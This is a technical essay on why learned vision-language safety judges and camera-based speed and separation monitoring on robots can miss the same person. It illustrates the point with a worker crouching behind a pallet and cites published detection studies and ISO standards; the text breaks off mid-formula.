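# Shared perception failures in learned and classical robot safety layers

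## The safety layers of a robot and what independence means

A safety layer is any part of a robot or its workplace that can keep the robot from hurting someone after another part has failed. Robots that work near people usually have several. Some come from factory engineering, such as a controller that slows the arm when a worker approaches, a limit on how hard the arm can push, and an emergency stop button. Others are newer and use machine learning, mainly large models that take in camera images and text and assess whether the robot's next action is safe. Engineers combine layers because one can catch what another misses. This works as long as the layers don't fail at the same time, but two layers that detect people with the same camera may well do so.

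### From the policy to the stop button

Robot engineers call the program that chooses the robot's actions the policy. In an older factory cell, it is a fixed sequence of programmed movements. In many newer robots, it is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns images and an instruction in ordinary language into motor commands. Developers can train such a model to behave carefully around people, but Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* that training alone puts no barrier between a bad decision and the motors. The remaining layers are there to provide that barrier.

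A vision-language judge is a model that takes images and text and decides whether a robot's situation or planned action is safe. It can reject a plan to set a soft toy on a hot stove, even though the plan breaks no limit on speed, force or distance. To judge danger to people, it must detect that someone is there, roughly where they are, what they are doing, and what the robot is holding. *ASIMOV Benchmark v2*, a test suite for such models, uses generated images and videos in which a safe scene turns unsafe to test whether a model perceives the risk, reasons about it and triggers an intervention. Some judges can already trigger a stop. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that this Google model halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby.

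Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) is the classical way to do the same job. The robot slows or stops to stay at least the protective separation distance from any person. This is the smallest distance at which the robot can still stop before the person reaches it, and engineers calculate it from speeds and stopping times. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) sets the requirements in ISO 10218-2, its standard for industrial robot applications. SSM requires much less information than the judge does, only where the nearest person is and how fast the gap is closing. But it requires this information continuously and for every person. If no sensor reports a person who is present, the controller treats the space as empty and the robot runs at full speed without warning.

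Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it mild. In *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) list three requirements for force-based safety: reliable sensing or estimation of contact forces, controllers that prioritize regulating force, and hard limits at run time. None of these requires seeing the person, so force limiting would work in the dark. However, it acts only once the arm has touched somebody, and a blade or a hot pan can injure at forces far below any limit on pressure.

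The emergency stop needs no information about the person from sensors either, because it relies on a human to notice the danger, be within reach of the button and press it in time. ISO distinguishes it from the protective stop, which a safeguard such as SSM triggers automatically.

Kim and colleagues sort most of these safety mechanisms into two gates. A decision gate screens plans before the robot starts on them, and an action gate alters or blocks motor commands as the last line of defense. They argue for using both because each covers a weakness of the other. A physical safety filter cannot determine that handing over a knife is dangerous in a given context, and a model that reasons about meaning is too slow to prevent a collision. The gates complement each other for hazards like these, but both depend on the robot detecting that a person is present, so a missed detection can defeat both.

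One of their worked examples illustrates this, though they use it to make a different point. A household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks in. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would make the robot stop while still holding the pan. In their design, the monitoring layer responds to the burn risk by setting a keep-out region around the child, with a clearance of 1.0 metre instead of the 0.3 metre used for an ordinary collision risk. The action gate enforces that region while the robot finds somewhere farther away to put the pan down. This is a sensible way to avoid a pointless stop, but it makes both gates depend on the same estimate of where the child is, so if the monitoring layer never detects the child, there is no keep-out region to enforce.

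### A worker behind a pallet

In an invented but ordinary case, an arm stacks boxes on pallets in an open (unfenced) cell. A single overhead RGB-D camera, which records colour and the distance to each point in the image, covers the floor. Its images go to the judge and to a human detector, a program that finds people in camera or depth images and is now usually a neural network. SSM computes its distances from the detector's output.

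A worker comes in for a roll of labels and crouches behind a half-loaded pallet. The camera hangs over the arm, so it sees the far side of the pallet at a slant, and the boxes hide all but a strip of the worker's back. The detector finds nobody, so SSM has nobody to keep a distance from, and the arm continues at full speed. The judge receives the same image, classifies the strip of back as packaging, and approves the next move.

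Each of these errors is a missed detection, in which the layer does not report a person who is in the monitored space. Force limiting and the stop button do not depend on the camera. Force limiting would reduce the force of a collision if this arm has it, and the stop button would help if a colleague were watching.

### Where the holes lie

Defense in depth means using several layers of protection, each meant to stop harms that another lets through. It is usually pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where each slice is a layer and each hole is a circumstance in which that layer fails. An accident happens only when holes line up through every slice. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* applies this picture to the company's robots, with diagrams for semantic safeguards (whether an action makes sense in its setting), physical safeguards (whether the robot will hit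 something) and operational safeguards (how people run the robot). In this account, no layer is a perfect barrier, but together the layers help prevent accidents.

They do, provided the holes lie in different places. The share of encounters in which all layers miss the person is the joint miss rate, and for the judge and SSM it is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{judge misses}) \times P(\text{SSM misses} \mid \text{judge misses}).$$

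The last factor is the chance that SSM misses a person whom the judge has missed. Independence means that this chance is no higher than SSM's miss rate over all encounters. Suppose each layer misses one person in a hundred. If the layers are independent, both miss the same person once in ten thousand encounters. If SSM misses everyone the judge misses, the last factor is 1, the joint miss rate is one in a hundred, and SSM adds no protection. Each layer's own miss rate is the same in both cases, so testing the layers separately cannot reveal which case applies.

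The Swiss cheese analogy also leaves out how the slices connect. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's technical report on an earlier model, describes high-level safety reasoning that triggers low-level physical subsystems, such as collision avoidance, when needed. A collision-avoidance controller is a second slice if it runs all the time on its own sensing, but if it runs only when the reasoning model triggers it, it is part of the first slice, at least for a person that the model has missed.

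Separate hardware does not guarantee independence either. Kim and colleagues ask that a guardrail share no parameters, training objectives or optimization procedure with the model it guards, and that its designers minimize statistical coupling, such as common pretraining data. They concede that this is hard when the guardrail is a large model, because models from different companies can share training data, design choices and evaluation methods, and so tend to fail together. They call for measures of how much two systems' failures overlap. On this view, independence is a matter of degree and has to be measured, and separate wiring is only weak evidence of it.

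### Common causes and common modes

Reliability engineers met this problem long before robots had judges. If two power supplies are plugged into the same socket, the second doesn't protect against a dead socket. The entry *common cause failures* (2015) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, describes failures in which a single cause affects several items otherwise considered independent, making redundancy less effective. According to *On the definition of common-cause failures*, a technical note in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, these failures have occurred in virtually all complex systems that use redundancy for reliability, and they contribute heavily to the risk of running nuclear plants. The note also criticizes the lack of an agreed meaning for the term.

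Common-mode failure also has more than one definition. Electropedia's *common mode failures* (2024) requires only that different items fail in the same way, and allows the causes to differ. Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), an older entry from nuclear engineering, also requires a single cause. The nuclear definition is more useful for the layers of a robot. A common-cause failure is then a failure of two or more layers from one shared cause, and a common-mode failure is a common-cause failure in which the layers fail in the same way, here by missing the same person.

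The difference affects whether comparing the layers can reveal a failure. Suppose the judge and SSM run on one computer and it overheats. The judge's answer arrives too late to be useful, and SSM computes a wrong distance. Because the symptoms differ, a check that compares the layers has a fair chance of detecting a problem. With the crouching worker, both outputs imply an empty floor, and an operator would ordinarily take that agreement as reassurance.

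### What a safety rating covers

Factory safety equipment is safety-rated, meaning that its makers have designed it, and assessors have examined it, under functional safety standards to perform a protective function with a stated reliability. Google DeepMind's models can detect people who enter the robot's working area, and the robot is then meant to stop work, but the company says the feature "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

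ISO 13849-1 (ISO, 2023) sorts the safety functions of machinery into five performance levels, from a to e, and measures their reliability by the frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Most industrial robot applications need fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, which corresponds to performance level d, according to Brandt (2023) in *The dual aspects of robot safety*, an article for the robot maker Universal Robots. That limit equals one dangerous failure in about 114 years of continuous running. Brandt stresses that it applies to the entire safety function, including external equipment. For SSM in the pallet cell, that would cover the camera, the detector, the controller and whatever stops the arm.

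The revised robot standard no longer requires level d for every safety function. The sensor maker SICK explains in *More safety for humans and machines* that the standard now sets the level for each function according to its risk, and IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety firm, notes that a new class of very weak robots usually needs only level b. The term "safety-rated" is therefore imprecise unless the level is given.

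ISO counts common-cause failure among the factors that determine how often a safety function fails dangerously, and an annex to ISO 13849-1 gives a method for scoring the measures against it. That score covers only channels inside the safety-related control system, so it excludes an unrated vision-language judge. The SSM rating also does not show how often SSM and the judge would miss the same person.

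Another gap is that a self-test finds nothing when no part has broken. In the example of the crouching worker, the camera works, the network runs as its designers intended, and the controller responds correctly to its input. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the standard on the safety of the intended functionality of road vehicles, covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, which arise when the specification is inadequate or the system as built does not perform well enough. BSI, the British standards body, separates these hazards from those of system failures, which a different standard covers. In robots, a functional insufficiency is a dangerous limit of a system that is working as designed.

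When two safety layers share a camera, a broken camera can be easier to handle than an insufficiency in perception. If the camera dies, both layers lose their input at once, but the fault is simple to detect and the robot can stop. With an insufficiency, such as failing to recognize a person crouching behind a pallet, the image is clear, the output is confident and the arm keeps moving. A low rate of dangerous failures per hour does not limit how often this happens, because that depends on how often people crouch behind pallets.

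A more sensitive detector would catch more people when only a strip of their back is visible, but it would also cause more needless stops. Brandt describes the same problem with force limits. A robot that keeps stopping for no good reason annoys the people who work with it, and some of them will try to bypass or disable the safety function.

### Which robots share a view

Many certified cells do not have this form of the problem because their SSM uses laser scanners. The scanners measure the distance to whatever interrupts the beam and do not have to recognise it as a person, so an image that misleads the judge does not affect SSM. The shared camera is found in cells with camera-based SSM, and in mobile and humanoid robots that rely on vision to find people.

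That second group is growing and moving beyond the workplaces the factory rules were written for. ISO 10218-2 assumes an industrial workplace where public access is barred or restricted and the people near the robot are working adults. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a model that controls an entire humanoid as it walks, crouches and stretches to tidy a cluttered room. An engineer can work out what the pallets hide from a camera in a fixed cell, but a walking robot carries its cameras, so its blind spots change as it moves.

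## How camera-based separation monitoring finds a person

Camera-based speed and separation monitoring uses a stream of images to set a speed limit for the robot. The software repeats six steps several times a second. It captures an image, detects the people in it, looks up how far they are from the camera, calculates their distance from the robot, compares the smallest distance with the protective separation distance, and sends a speed command. The steps after detection use only the people the detector has reported, so they cannot correct for someone it missed.

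Researchers have built many versions of this loop. A 2025 review, *Perception and Computation for Speed and Separation Monitoring Architectures*, lists 34 studies. Fifteen use single-lens or stereo cameras, sometimes with other sensors. Most of the rest use time-of-flight sensors, which measure distance by timing reflected light.

### From image to speed command

The camera usually hangs above the robot cell or stands beside it. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (Amaya-Mejía, Duque-Suárez and colleagues, 2022) describes a Kinect depth camera mounted 3.45 metres up, covering an area of 4.2 by 3.1 metres. Software aligns the camera's colour and depth images so that each colour pixel has a distance.

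The detector then searches the colour image for people. In *A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics*, Pippera Badguna, Arab and Kodavalla (2025) shrink each frame to 640 by 640 pixels and run YOLOv8n, a small and fast object-detection network. The network outputs 8,400 candidate boxes, each with four numbers for its position and size and 80 scores, one for each kind of object the network can detect. The software keeps a box as a person only if "person" has the highest of the 80 scores and that score is above 0.65. It drops a box that scores 0.60 for "person", and also one that scores 0.70 for "person" and 0.75 for something else, and passes no information about either box to the later steps.

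Engineers have to choose that threshold, usually under pressure to avoid false alarms. In *Safe physical HRI*, Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019) used OpenPose, a network that marks keypoints such as the nose, elbows and wrists. They discarded keypoints with a confidence below 0.6 because these were often false positives, and they chose that value by running OpenPose on a scene with nobody in it. An empty scene is a good test for false alarms, but it cannot show how many keypoints of real people the threshold removes.

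The next step is to look up the detected person's depth. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods*, use the point of the body closest to the robot. Their software ignores very small values because stereo depth cameras sometimes return impossible distances close to zero when they fail to match their two views. For a single joint, it averages the depth over a window of about 10 by 10 pixels. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues had no depth data at the borders of their image, which they give as a reason their system missed people near the edge of the monitored area.

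The robot's position is easier to obtain, because the controller can calculate it from the joint angles. Bricher and Müller enclose the arm in an imaginary box and measure from the person to its faces. Svarny and colleagues measure between keypoints on the arm and keypoints on the person. A keypoint marks a joint, not the surface of the body, so they add a margin for the flesh and metal around it. With this margin, the robot has to stop when the operator's nose is 1.28 metres from the gripper, instead of 1.17 metres. They left out the operator's lower body because the operator was expected to reach in only with the upper body.

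In the last two steps, the system compares the person's distance with set limits and adjusts the robot's speed. In the simplest mode of Amaya-Mejía and colleagues' system, the robot runs at its nominal speed when the nearest person is more than 1.55 metres from its base, slows to half speed between 1.55 and 0.80 metres, and stops within 0.80 metres. Bricher and Müller's robot slows without stopping, to a speed at which a collision would stay within the force and pressure limits for the body part concerned. Pippera Badguna and colleagues do not measure distance. They divide the image into vertical strips and stop the robot if a person is in the middle half, or slow it if a person is in either outer quarter.

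### The protective separation distance

The distance used in the comparison comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots that ISO published in 2016. Svarny and colleagues give the formula as

$$S_p(t_0) = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r,$$

where $t_0$ is the present moment. It adds up how far the person and the robot can move towards each other before the robot has stopped, and then adds allowances for measurement error. The last column of the table works through an example in which the person walks at 1.6 m/s and the robot moves at 1.0 m/s, takes 0.37 seconds to react and needs another 0.30 seconds to stop.

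| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and stops | 1.6 × (0.37 + 0.30) = 1.07 m |
| $S_r$ | Distance the robot covers before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.37 = 0.37 m |
| $S_s$ | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.15 m |
| $C$ | Distance a body part can intrude into the sensing field before the sensor detects it | 0 m |
| $Z_d$ | Uncertainty in the measured position of the person | 0.40 m |
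| $Z_r$ | Uncertainty in the position of the robot | 0.01 m |
| $S_p$ | Protective separation distance | 2.00 m |

The stopping distance of 0.15 metres assumes that the robot brakes evenly, averaging half its initial speed for 0.30 seconds. The reaction time and the two uncertainties are close to those Bricher and Müller measured with one of their detectors. Their reaction time of 0.37 seconds already includes the time the robot took to slow down, so the example is slightly cautious.

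The person's walking accounts for more than half of the two metres. The specification prescribes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s when the system does not measure how fast people move, and Bricher and Müller add that this rises to 2.0 m/s at distances below half a metre. In the example, each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres, because the person and the robot both keep moving during the delay.

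Different inputs give very different distances. Svarny and colleagues calculated 1.17 metres for a robot with the same top speed, mainly because they assumed a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and set $Z_d$ to zero, relying on the margins around the keypoints instead. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues calculated 0.80 metres for an arm moving at 0.5 m/s. They left out both position uncertainties, partly because they lacked the data to evaluate them and partly because they considered them negligible. An error of 0.40 metres, as in the example, would increase their distance by half.

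ISO moved most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, including the formula, into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2. The new edition has a clause on SSM and an annex on the separation distance, Annex L, which is normative, so anyone who claims to meet the standard has to follow it. According to Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, the 2025 revision refines the distance calculation. Published camera systems still use the 2016 formula, but an engineer commissioning a cell today should work from the annex. Europe has adopted the standard without modification, and BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2* (2025) gives March 2027 as the deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards. The standard does not cover hazards that arise when an arm travels on a mobile platform.

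### When the detector reports nobody

Every term in the formula concerns a person whose position the system has measured or is about to measure. $Z_d$ covers only measurement tolerance, which means small errors in that position. In *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot Arm*, Podgorelec, Uran and colleagues (2023) give typical causes of such errors in a laser-based system, such as low scanner resolution and errors in aligning sets of measured points. $Z_d$ does not cover a missed detection, which leaves the person out of the calculation.

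Bricher and Müller calculated position errors only from the samples in which the detector had produced a position, and counted the rest as failed identifications. A detector could therefore locate people to within a few centimetres whenever it found them, and still miss one person in ten. The formula would still give that detector a short separation distance. Doubling $Z_d$ in the example raises the distance to 2.4 metres, but an undetected worker half a metre from the arm still does not trigger a stop.

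The intrusion term $C$ comes closer, since it allows for the distance a hand travels before the sensor detects it, but it assumes that the sensor eventually does. Bricher and Müller set this term to zero because one pixel of their camera covers at most 8.5 millimetres at a distance of 4 metres, and the rules permit engineers to neglect anything below 14 millimetres. This justification concerns only the camera's resolution, and the network may still fail to recognise a hand that the image shows in fine detail.

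What happens next depends on how the programmer has handled an empty list. The controller looks for the smallest distance to any detected person,

$$d = \min_{i \in D} d_i,$$

where $D$ is the set of people that the detector has reported and $d_i$ is the distance from person $i$ to the robot. It slows or stops the robot if $d$ is no larger than $S_p$. If $D$ is empty, there is no smallest distance, and the programmer has to decide what the controller does instead. Running at full speed is the convenient choice, because a cell is empty most of the time and a robot that stopped whenever it detected nobody would never work. This choice treats "no person detected" as if it meant "no person present". The first is the output of a program and the second is a fact about the cell, and the controller has access only to the first.

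Pippera Badguna and colleagues explicitly set their system to default to the "normal" command when it has detected nobody for three seconds. The delay is useful when a detector loses someone for a few frames, but it would not help the worker in the pallet cell. He walks in upright, the detector finds him, and the robot slows or stops. He then crouches behind the boxes, the detections end, and three seconds later the robot returns to normal speed with him still beside it. Amaya-Mejía and colleagues use a tracking program to predict where a person is when the detector fails. This also works best for short gaps in detection, and it needs at least one detection to start from.

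Their test gives an idea of how often a camera system misses people. They labelled the heads of people walking around the robot in a 900-frame video and compared the labels with the system's output. In the zone nearest the robot, recall was 91.5%, so the system failed to place people in that zone in 8.5% of the cases where they were there. Recall fell to 81.9% in the middle zone and 57.4% in the outer one. In most of these errors the system did not detect the person at all, and in comparatively few it placed them in the wrong zone.

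In their conclusion, Amaya-Mejía and colleagues cite the accuracy (97.9%) and precision (99.5%) for the nearest zone as evidence that the system keeps operators safe. Neither figure isolates the people the system missed, because accuracy also counts the cases in which it correctly reported nobody in the zone, and precision measures how often its reports of people were right. Recall was 91.5%, but the robot would not necessarily have ignored 8.5% of visitors, because someone missed in one frame may be found in the next. Calculating the share of visitors missed would require grouping the frames into encounters.

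Pippera Badguna and colleagues report a collision avoidance rate of 98% for each of the three control methods they compared, but do not explain the other 2%. In their scripted trial, one person stepped into the outer zone, moved to the middle, returned and left, spending ten seconds at each stage. The person was never hidden behind anything, so the trial did not test how the three-second rule handles someone who is out of sight but still there.

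### Four detection methods on one camera

Bricher and Müller describe in unusual detail how such a system performs, including its failures. They tested four deep-learning methods with a single Intel RealSense D435i RGB-D camera and a KUKA robot arm built for work near people. Body recognition draws a box around the person, and body segmentation traces the person's outline. Pose estimation locates the joints, and body-part segmentation outlines the head, arms, torso and legs separately. The networks for the first three methods were trained on the same set of labelled photographs, MS COCO.

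To measure the delay, Bricher and Müller had the robot controller flash a light bulb in view of the camera. The vision software had to register the flash, run the full detection and depth lookup, and slow the robot. They repeated this for 300 seconds per method and recorded the longest delay. The delay was longest when the bulb flashed just after the camera had taken an image, because most of the processing then had to run twice. The table shows the longest delay for each method, the distance a person walks in that time, and the time the robot took to complete a job described below.

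| Method | Longest delay | Distance walked at 1.6 m/s | Cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body recognition | 370 ms | 0.59 m | 24.84 ± 2.31 s |
| Body segmentation | 559 ms | 0.89 m | 25.60 ± 0.41 s |
| Pose estimation | 305 ms | 0.49 m | 22.81 ± 1.17 s |
| Body-part segmentation | 812 ms | 1.30 m | 22.78 ± 0.37 s |
| Laser scanner | – | – | 26.98 ± 0.59 s |
| No sensor, always slow | – | – | 35.08 ± 0.04 s |

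These delays are much longer than the 36 to 54 milliseconds that Amaya-Mejía and colleagues found in their reaction tests. Much of the difference probably comes from how they measured, since they started timing when the vision system sent its result, after image processing.

Bricher and Müller then attached 25 markers to one person and compared the positions from each method with those from a motion-capture system. The person stood, sat, walked from side to side, gesticulated and lifted a box, mostly 2.5 to 6 metres from the camera. The position error for body recognition was about 0.40 metres in one direction, the value used in the worked example, and 0.77 metres in another. They attribute much of the larger error to the small number of markers, because the body point the software picked as closest was often not a marked one. The 0.40 metres is not a worst case, because they calculated it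 from average errors and standard deviations. In one walking test at 5.5 metres, the standard deviation in one direction was 1.17 metres.

An identification counted as failed if the method produced no position or a depth below 0.5 or above 8 metres. Body recognition never failed while the person stood or sat. It failed in 3% of samples when the person walked at a distance of 3.5 metres, in 7% at 5.5 metres, and in 7% when the person lifted a box. Body segmentation never failed in these tests. Both methods used the same type of camera image, so body recognition's failures probably came at least partly from its network rather than from what the camera could see.

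The percentages do not show how those misses were spread over time. Each test lasted three minutes and produced about 1,000 samples, so 7% corresponds to 70 samples, or nearly 13 seconds. Scattered misses would each have lasted about a fifth of a second before the next sample corrected them, but a single run of misses would have left the person out of the calculation for long enough to walk up to the robot.

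The methods that look for body parts missed arms far more often than they missed the whole person. Pose estimation missed the right upper arm in 31% of samples both when the person stood 2.5 metres away and when the person sat 4 metres away. It missed the right lower arm in 23% of samples in one walking test. Body-part segmentation was generally more reliable, but it missed the left lower arm in 41% of samples when the person sat 5.5 metres away with outstretched arms. Neither method missed the torso, and only pose estimation missed the head, in 5% of samples during box lifting.

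Failing to detect an arm can be dangerous even if the system detects the rest of the person. An outstretched arm is often the part closest to the robot. Without it, the software measures the distance to the torso or a shoulder, which may be half a metre farther away. That error is much larger than the 0.15 metres of depth uncertainty that Bricher and Müller determined for body-part segmentation. Missing a body part can also lead the system to choose the wrong speed. Their robot may move at 200 millimetres per second near a thigh but only 50 near the skull, so if the system misses a head and detects a thigh, the robot can move at four times the permitted speed.

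Bricher and Müller also remark, in a single sentence, that their recognition approach cannot identify human bodies at all "at certain poses". They do not name the poses or say how often this happened. The remark presumably refers to poses outside their tables, since no test in the tables comes close to a complete failure to find the person. The tables include no crouching, kneeling or lying poses. For a safety function, this failure may be the most important finding in the paper.

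The cycle times come from a job in which the robot tightened three screws on an engine block while a worker did other tasks at the same block. Bricher and Müller ran it ten times with each method. Body-part segmentation was the fastest despite its long delay, finishing more than 15% sooner than the laser scanner and 35% sooner than a robot that always moved slowly. Bricher and Müller attribute the scanner's result to its conservative allowance for intrusion. The speed rules also differed, so the comparison doesn't measure detection quality alone. When the scanner detected something, the robot dropped to the lowest speed for any body part, while the body-part methods could permit a higher speed near less sensitive parts.

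Cycle time is also an awkward measure for a safety layer, because a robot that fails to detect someone doesn't slow down and so finishes early. There is some evidence that missed detections do not explain the results. Cycle times varied most with body recognition and pose estimation, which Bricher and Müller attribute to the robot slowing after both methods performed less well on a partly hidden body. At least some perception problems in their cell therefore led to lower speed. But the rule they describe slows the robot when a body part is too close, and a part that the software has not detected cannot trigger it.

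The paper acknowledges that the study involved one person, one task, few repetitions, simplified baselines and no formal statistical testing. It describes the work as a feasibility study, not a certifiable safety system, and says that production use would first require further work on reliability, fail-safe behaviour and the use of several cameras to check each other. The failure rates are evidence that misses happen and vary with pose and method, but there is too little data to predict how often a system in another cell would miss a different worker.

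### Recognising people or reacting to any object

Occupancy-based monitoring avoids the problem of recognising people by reacting to anything that enters a space that should be empty. Svarny and colleagues describe the usual industrial form, in which a safety-rated scanner monitors a zone around the robot and stops the robot when an object above a minimum size enters. Podgorelec and colleagues take a similar approach with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and treat whatever has entered the workspace as a single rigid body.

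A monitor that can't tell people from other objects stops the robot needlessly. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, point out that other robots and automated vehicles also enter a robot's workspace, to bring parts or help with the task. A monitor that recognizes them can let the robot keep working. Recognition also allows a separate limit for each body part, which is how Bricher and Müller's fastest methods saved time. These gains depend on correct classification. Mistaking a person for a vehicle removes that person's SSM protection, while the opposite error only delays the robot by a few seconds.

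In the pallet cell, the visible strip of the worker's back is too small for the human detector to recognize, but it still appears as a solid surface in the depth image. An occupancy monitor would stop the arm if that surface exceeded the minimum size, but it would also stop for every new pallet and misplaced box. The engineers would probably then exclude the pallet area, where the worker is crouching, from monitoring. If the boxes hid him completely, neither design would detect him unless the monitor treated hidden space as occupied.

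Bajrami and colleagues use both approaches, but for separate tasks. In the two factory cells they studied, a laser scanner performed the SSM and reacted to whatever entered its field. An RGB-D camera with pose estimation recorded where people went over several shifts and whether they were working at the cell or just passing. The software used these records to propose a new size for the protective field, which a safety engineer reviewed before anything changed. In one cell the safety distance could shrink from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, and productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average.

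The camera in this arrangement does not trigger the robot's stops. If it misses people, the proposed field may suit the traffic in the cell badly, but the field must still satisfy the separation formula, and the scanner still monitors it. Bajrami and colleagues report that the companies would not have allowed the installation otherwise. The researchers would like to adjust the field while the robot is running, which would require safety-rated perception, and they expect that to be considerably more demanding. They suggest trying this on mobile robots, because these already carry cameras for navigation and handling objects.

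## How vision-language judges come to depend on the same view

Whether a vision-language judge and SSM miss the same people depends largely on where the judge gets its information. The judge does not have to draw a box around a person or calculate a separation distance, so it might miss different people than SSM does. In several published designs, however, the judge and the physical safety layer use the same sensors, or one uses the other's output.

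### What a judge receives and returns

*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge in unusual detail. The benchmark consists of simulated household tasks in safe and unsafe versions, such as putting a power bank on a tray or on a stove. As one possible safeguard, the researchers placed a judge between the robot's policy and its motors. The judge receives the instruction, one colour image from a camera in front of the scene, a short label for the planned action, such as "insert" or "pour", and optionally the names of the objects involved. It returns a risk score from 0 to 1, a decision to allow or refuse the action, and a brief reason. If it refuses, the robot holds still.

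Their default judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, took an average of 3.04 seconds to answer. The software therefore queries it at the start of a task and then about every 20 control steps, and applies the latest answer in between. This works for a fork near a socket, because the danger is there from the start, but less well for a person who walks in. At 1.6 m/s, the walking speed used for SSM, someone covers 4.9 metres in 3.04 seconds, and may already have been walking for a while when the query starts. The slowest detection method that Bricher and Müller tested took 0.81 seconds.

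Other systems receive more than one image. Gemini Robotics ER 2, the Google model that can halt a humanoid, accepts text, images, video and audio, according to its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026). It returns text, which can include a call to a developer-defined function, such as a stop command. In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) gave their models 2 to 32 consecutive video frames. In half of their configurations, they added the robot's motion and lidar measurements of the distance to obstacles. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026), a benchmark for humanoid robots, tests a language model that directs the robot and uses a software tool to get the distance to a person from a depth camera.

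### Four routes to a shared failure

The simplest reason for a judge and SSM to fail together is that they use the same camera. If a pallet completely hides a worker from that camera, neither program can find him, however different they are. Another kind of camera, such as a thermal one, can help in darkness but can't image a worker through a solid pallet. When the worker is partly visible, one program may find him even if the other misses him. The SSM software might discard a box that scores just below its threshold, while a judge might recognise a boot in the same image. A second program using the same camera can therefore add some protection, but only when the image contains some evidence of the person.

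The two layers can also share a detector or a depth map, so that the judge receives a list of people or distances that the SSM software has already computed. Engineers have good reason to do this, because vision-language models are poor at judging distance from images. *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tested ten recent models and found mean depth errors from 0.31 metres, for OpenAI's Astra, to 0.95 metres. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a mean error of 0.93 metres, which makes a one-metre limit almost meaningless. Supplying measured distances solves this problem, but the judge then inherits every measurement mistake. If the detector misses a worker, that worker is also missing from the judge's list.

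In the humanoid benchmark, one Intel RealSense D435 supplies distances to both the language model and a separate monitor that checks whether the model obeys its safety rules. One rule limits the robot to 30% of its maximum speed when a person is less than a metre away. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* acknowledges that the camera is not safety-rated and states that none of its safety rules depends on the camera's accuracy. That is reasonable for testing whether the model follows a rule at the distance it is given, but on a working robot the real distance matters. If the camera reports 1.5 metres when the person is 0.8 metres away, the model keeps the robot at full speed and the monitor finds that it has obeyed the rule.

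Models with similar training can miss the same things even when they use separate cameras. A vision-language model contains an image encoder, a network that turns pixels into the numerical features the rest of the model uses. Developers often reuse an encoder trained by someone else, and different encoders may have been trained on many of the same photographs. Those photographs probably include few taken from above of workers crouching behind pallets. A judge and a human detector trained on few such examples may both mistake a worker's back for packaging. Kim and colleagues conceded that this overlap was hard to avoid, and engineers have to measure it because they can rarely rule it out from documents. According to the ER 2 model card, for instance, Google trained the model on the Gemini 3.5 datasets and additional data for embodied reasoning, but the card does not list the images.

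The remaining route is the equipment around the perception software: calibration, clocks and computers. Calibration supplies the numbers that convert a pixel and its depth into a position in the room:

$$\mathbf{X} = R\,\bigl(d\,K^{-1}(u, v, 1)^{\top}\bigr) + \mathbf{t}.$$

Here $(u, v)$ is the pixel, $d$ is its depth, $K$ describes the camera's lens and image sensor, and $R$ and $\mathbf{t}$ give the camera's orientation and position. If a forklift knocks the camera two degrees out of line, a person four metres away appears about 14 centimetres from their true position. SSM then uses the wrong distance, as does a judge that receives positions calculated from the same numbers, but a judge that receives only the image is unaffected.

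A clock error can be worse. If the camera software delivers an old frame with a new timestamp, both layers may analyse an image of the empty floor from before the worker came in. A shared computer mostly causes delays. For example, a large model running on the same graphics processor as the human detector can slow the detector, which increases the separation distance SSM has to keep.

### AEGIS and the obstacle it has to be told about

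*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents AEGIS, a design in which a vision-language model identifies the obstacle for the physical safety layer. AEGIS adjusts the commands of a vision-language-action model so that a robot arm does not hit things on its way to a target. Unlike SSM, it steers the arm around an obstacle instead of keeping a protective separation distance, and Hu and colleagues tested it with household objects, not people. It still clearly shows how a mathematically sound safety layer can inherit the mistakes of a learned one.

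The software prepares the obstacle in five steps:

1. A vision-language model, GLM-4.5V, receives the instruction and a colour image and names the single most critical obstacle, such as "red milk carton".
2. GroundingDINO, an open-set detector, searches the same image for that name. An open-set detector looks for whatever a written description specifies, instead of choosing from a fixed list of objects. The software keeps only the box with the highest confidence.
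3. Depth data from the same viewpoint and from a second sensor behind the scene turn the boxed region into a cloud of points in space.
4. The software discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre of the cloud and then keeps only the largest remaining cluster.
5. It fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around that cluster.

A safety filter then keeps this ellipsoid apart from another one around the robot's gripper. The filter is a control barrier function, a mathematical rule that limits how quickly a system may approach an unsafe state. At each moment it solves

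$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_{u} \lVert u - u_{\text{vla}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h} \ge -10h,$$

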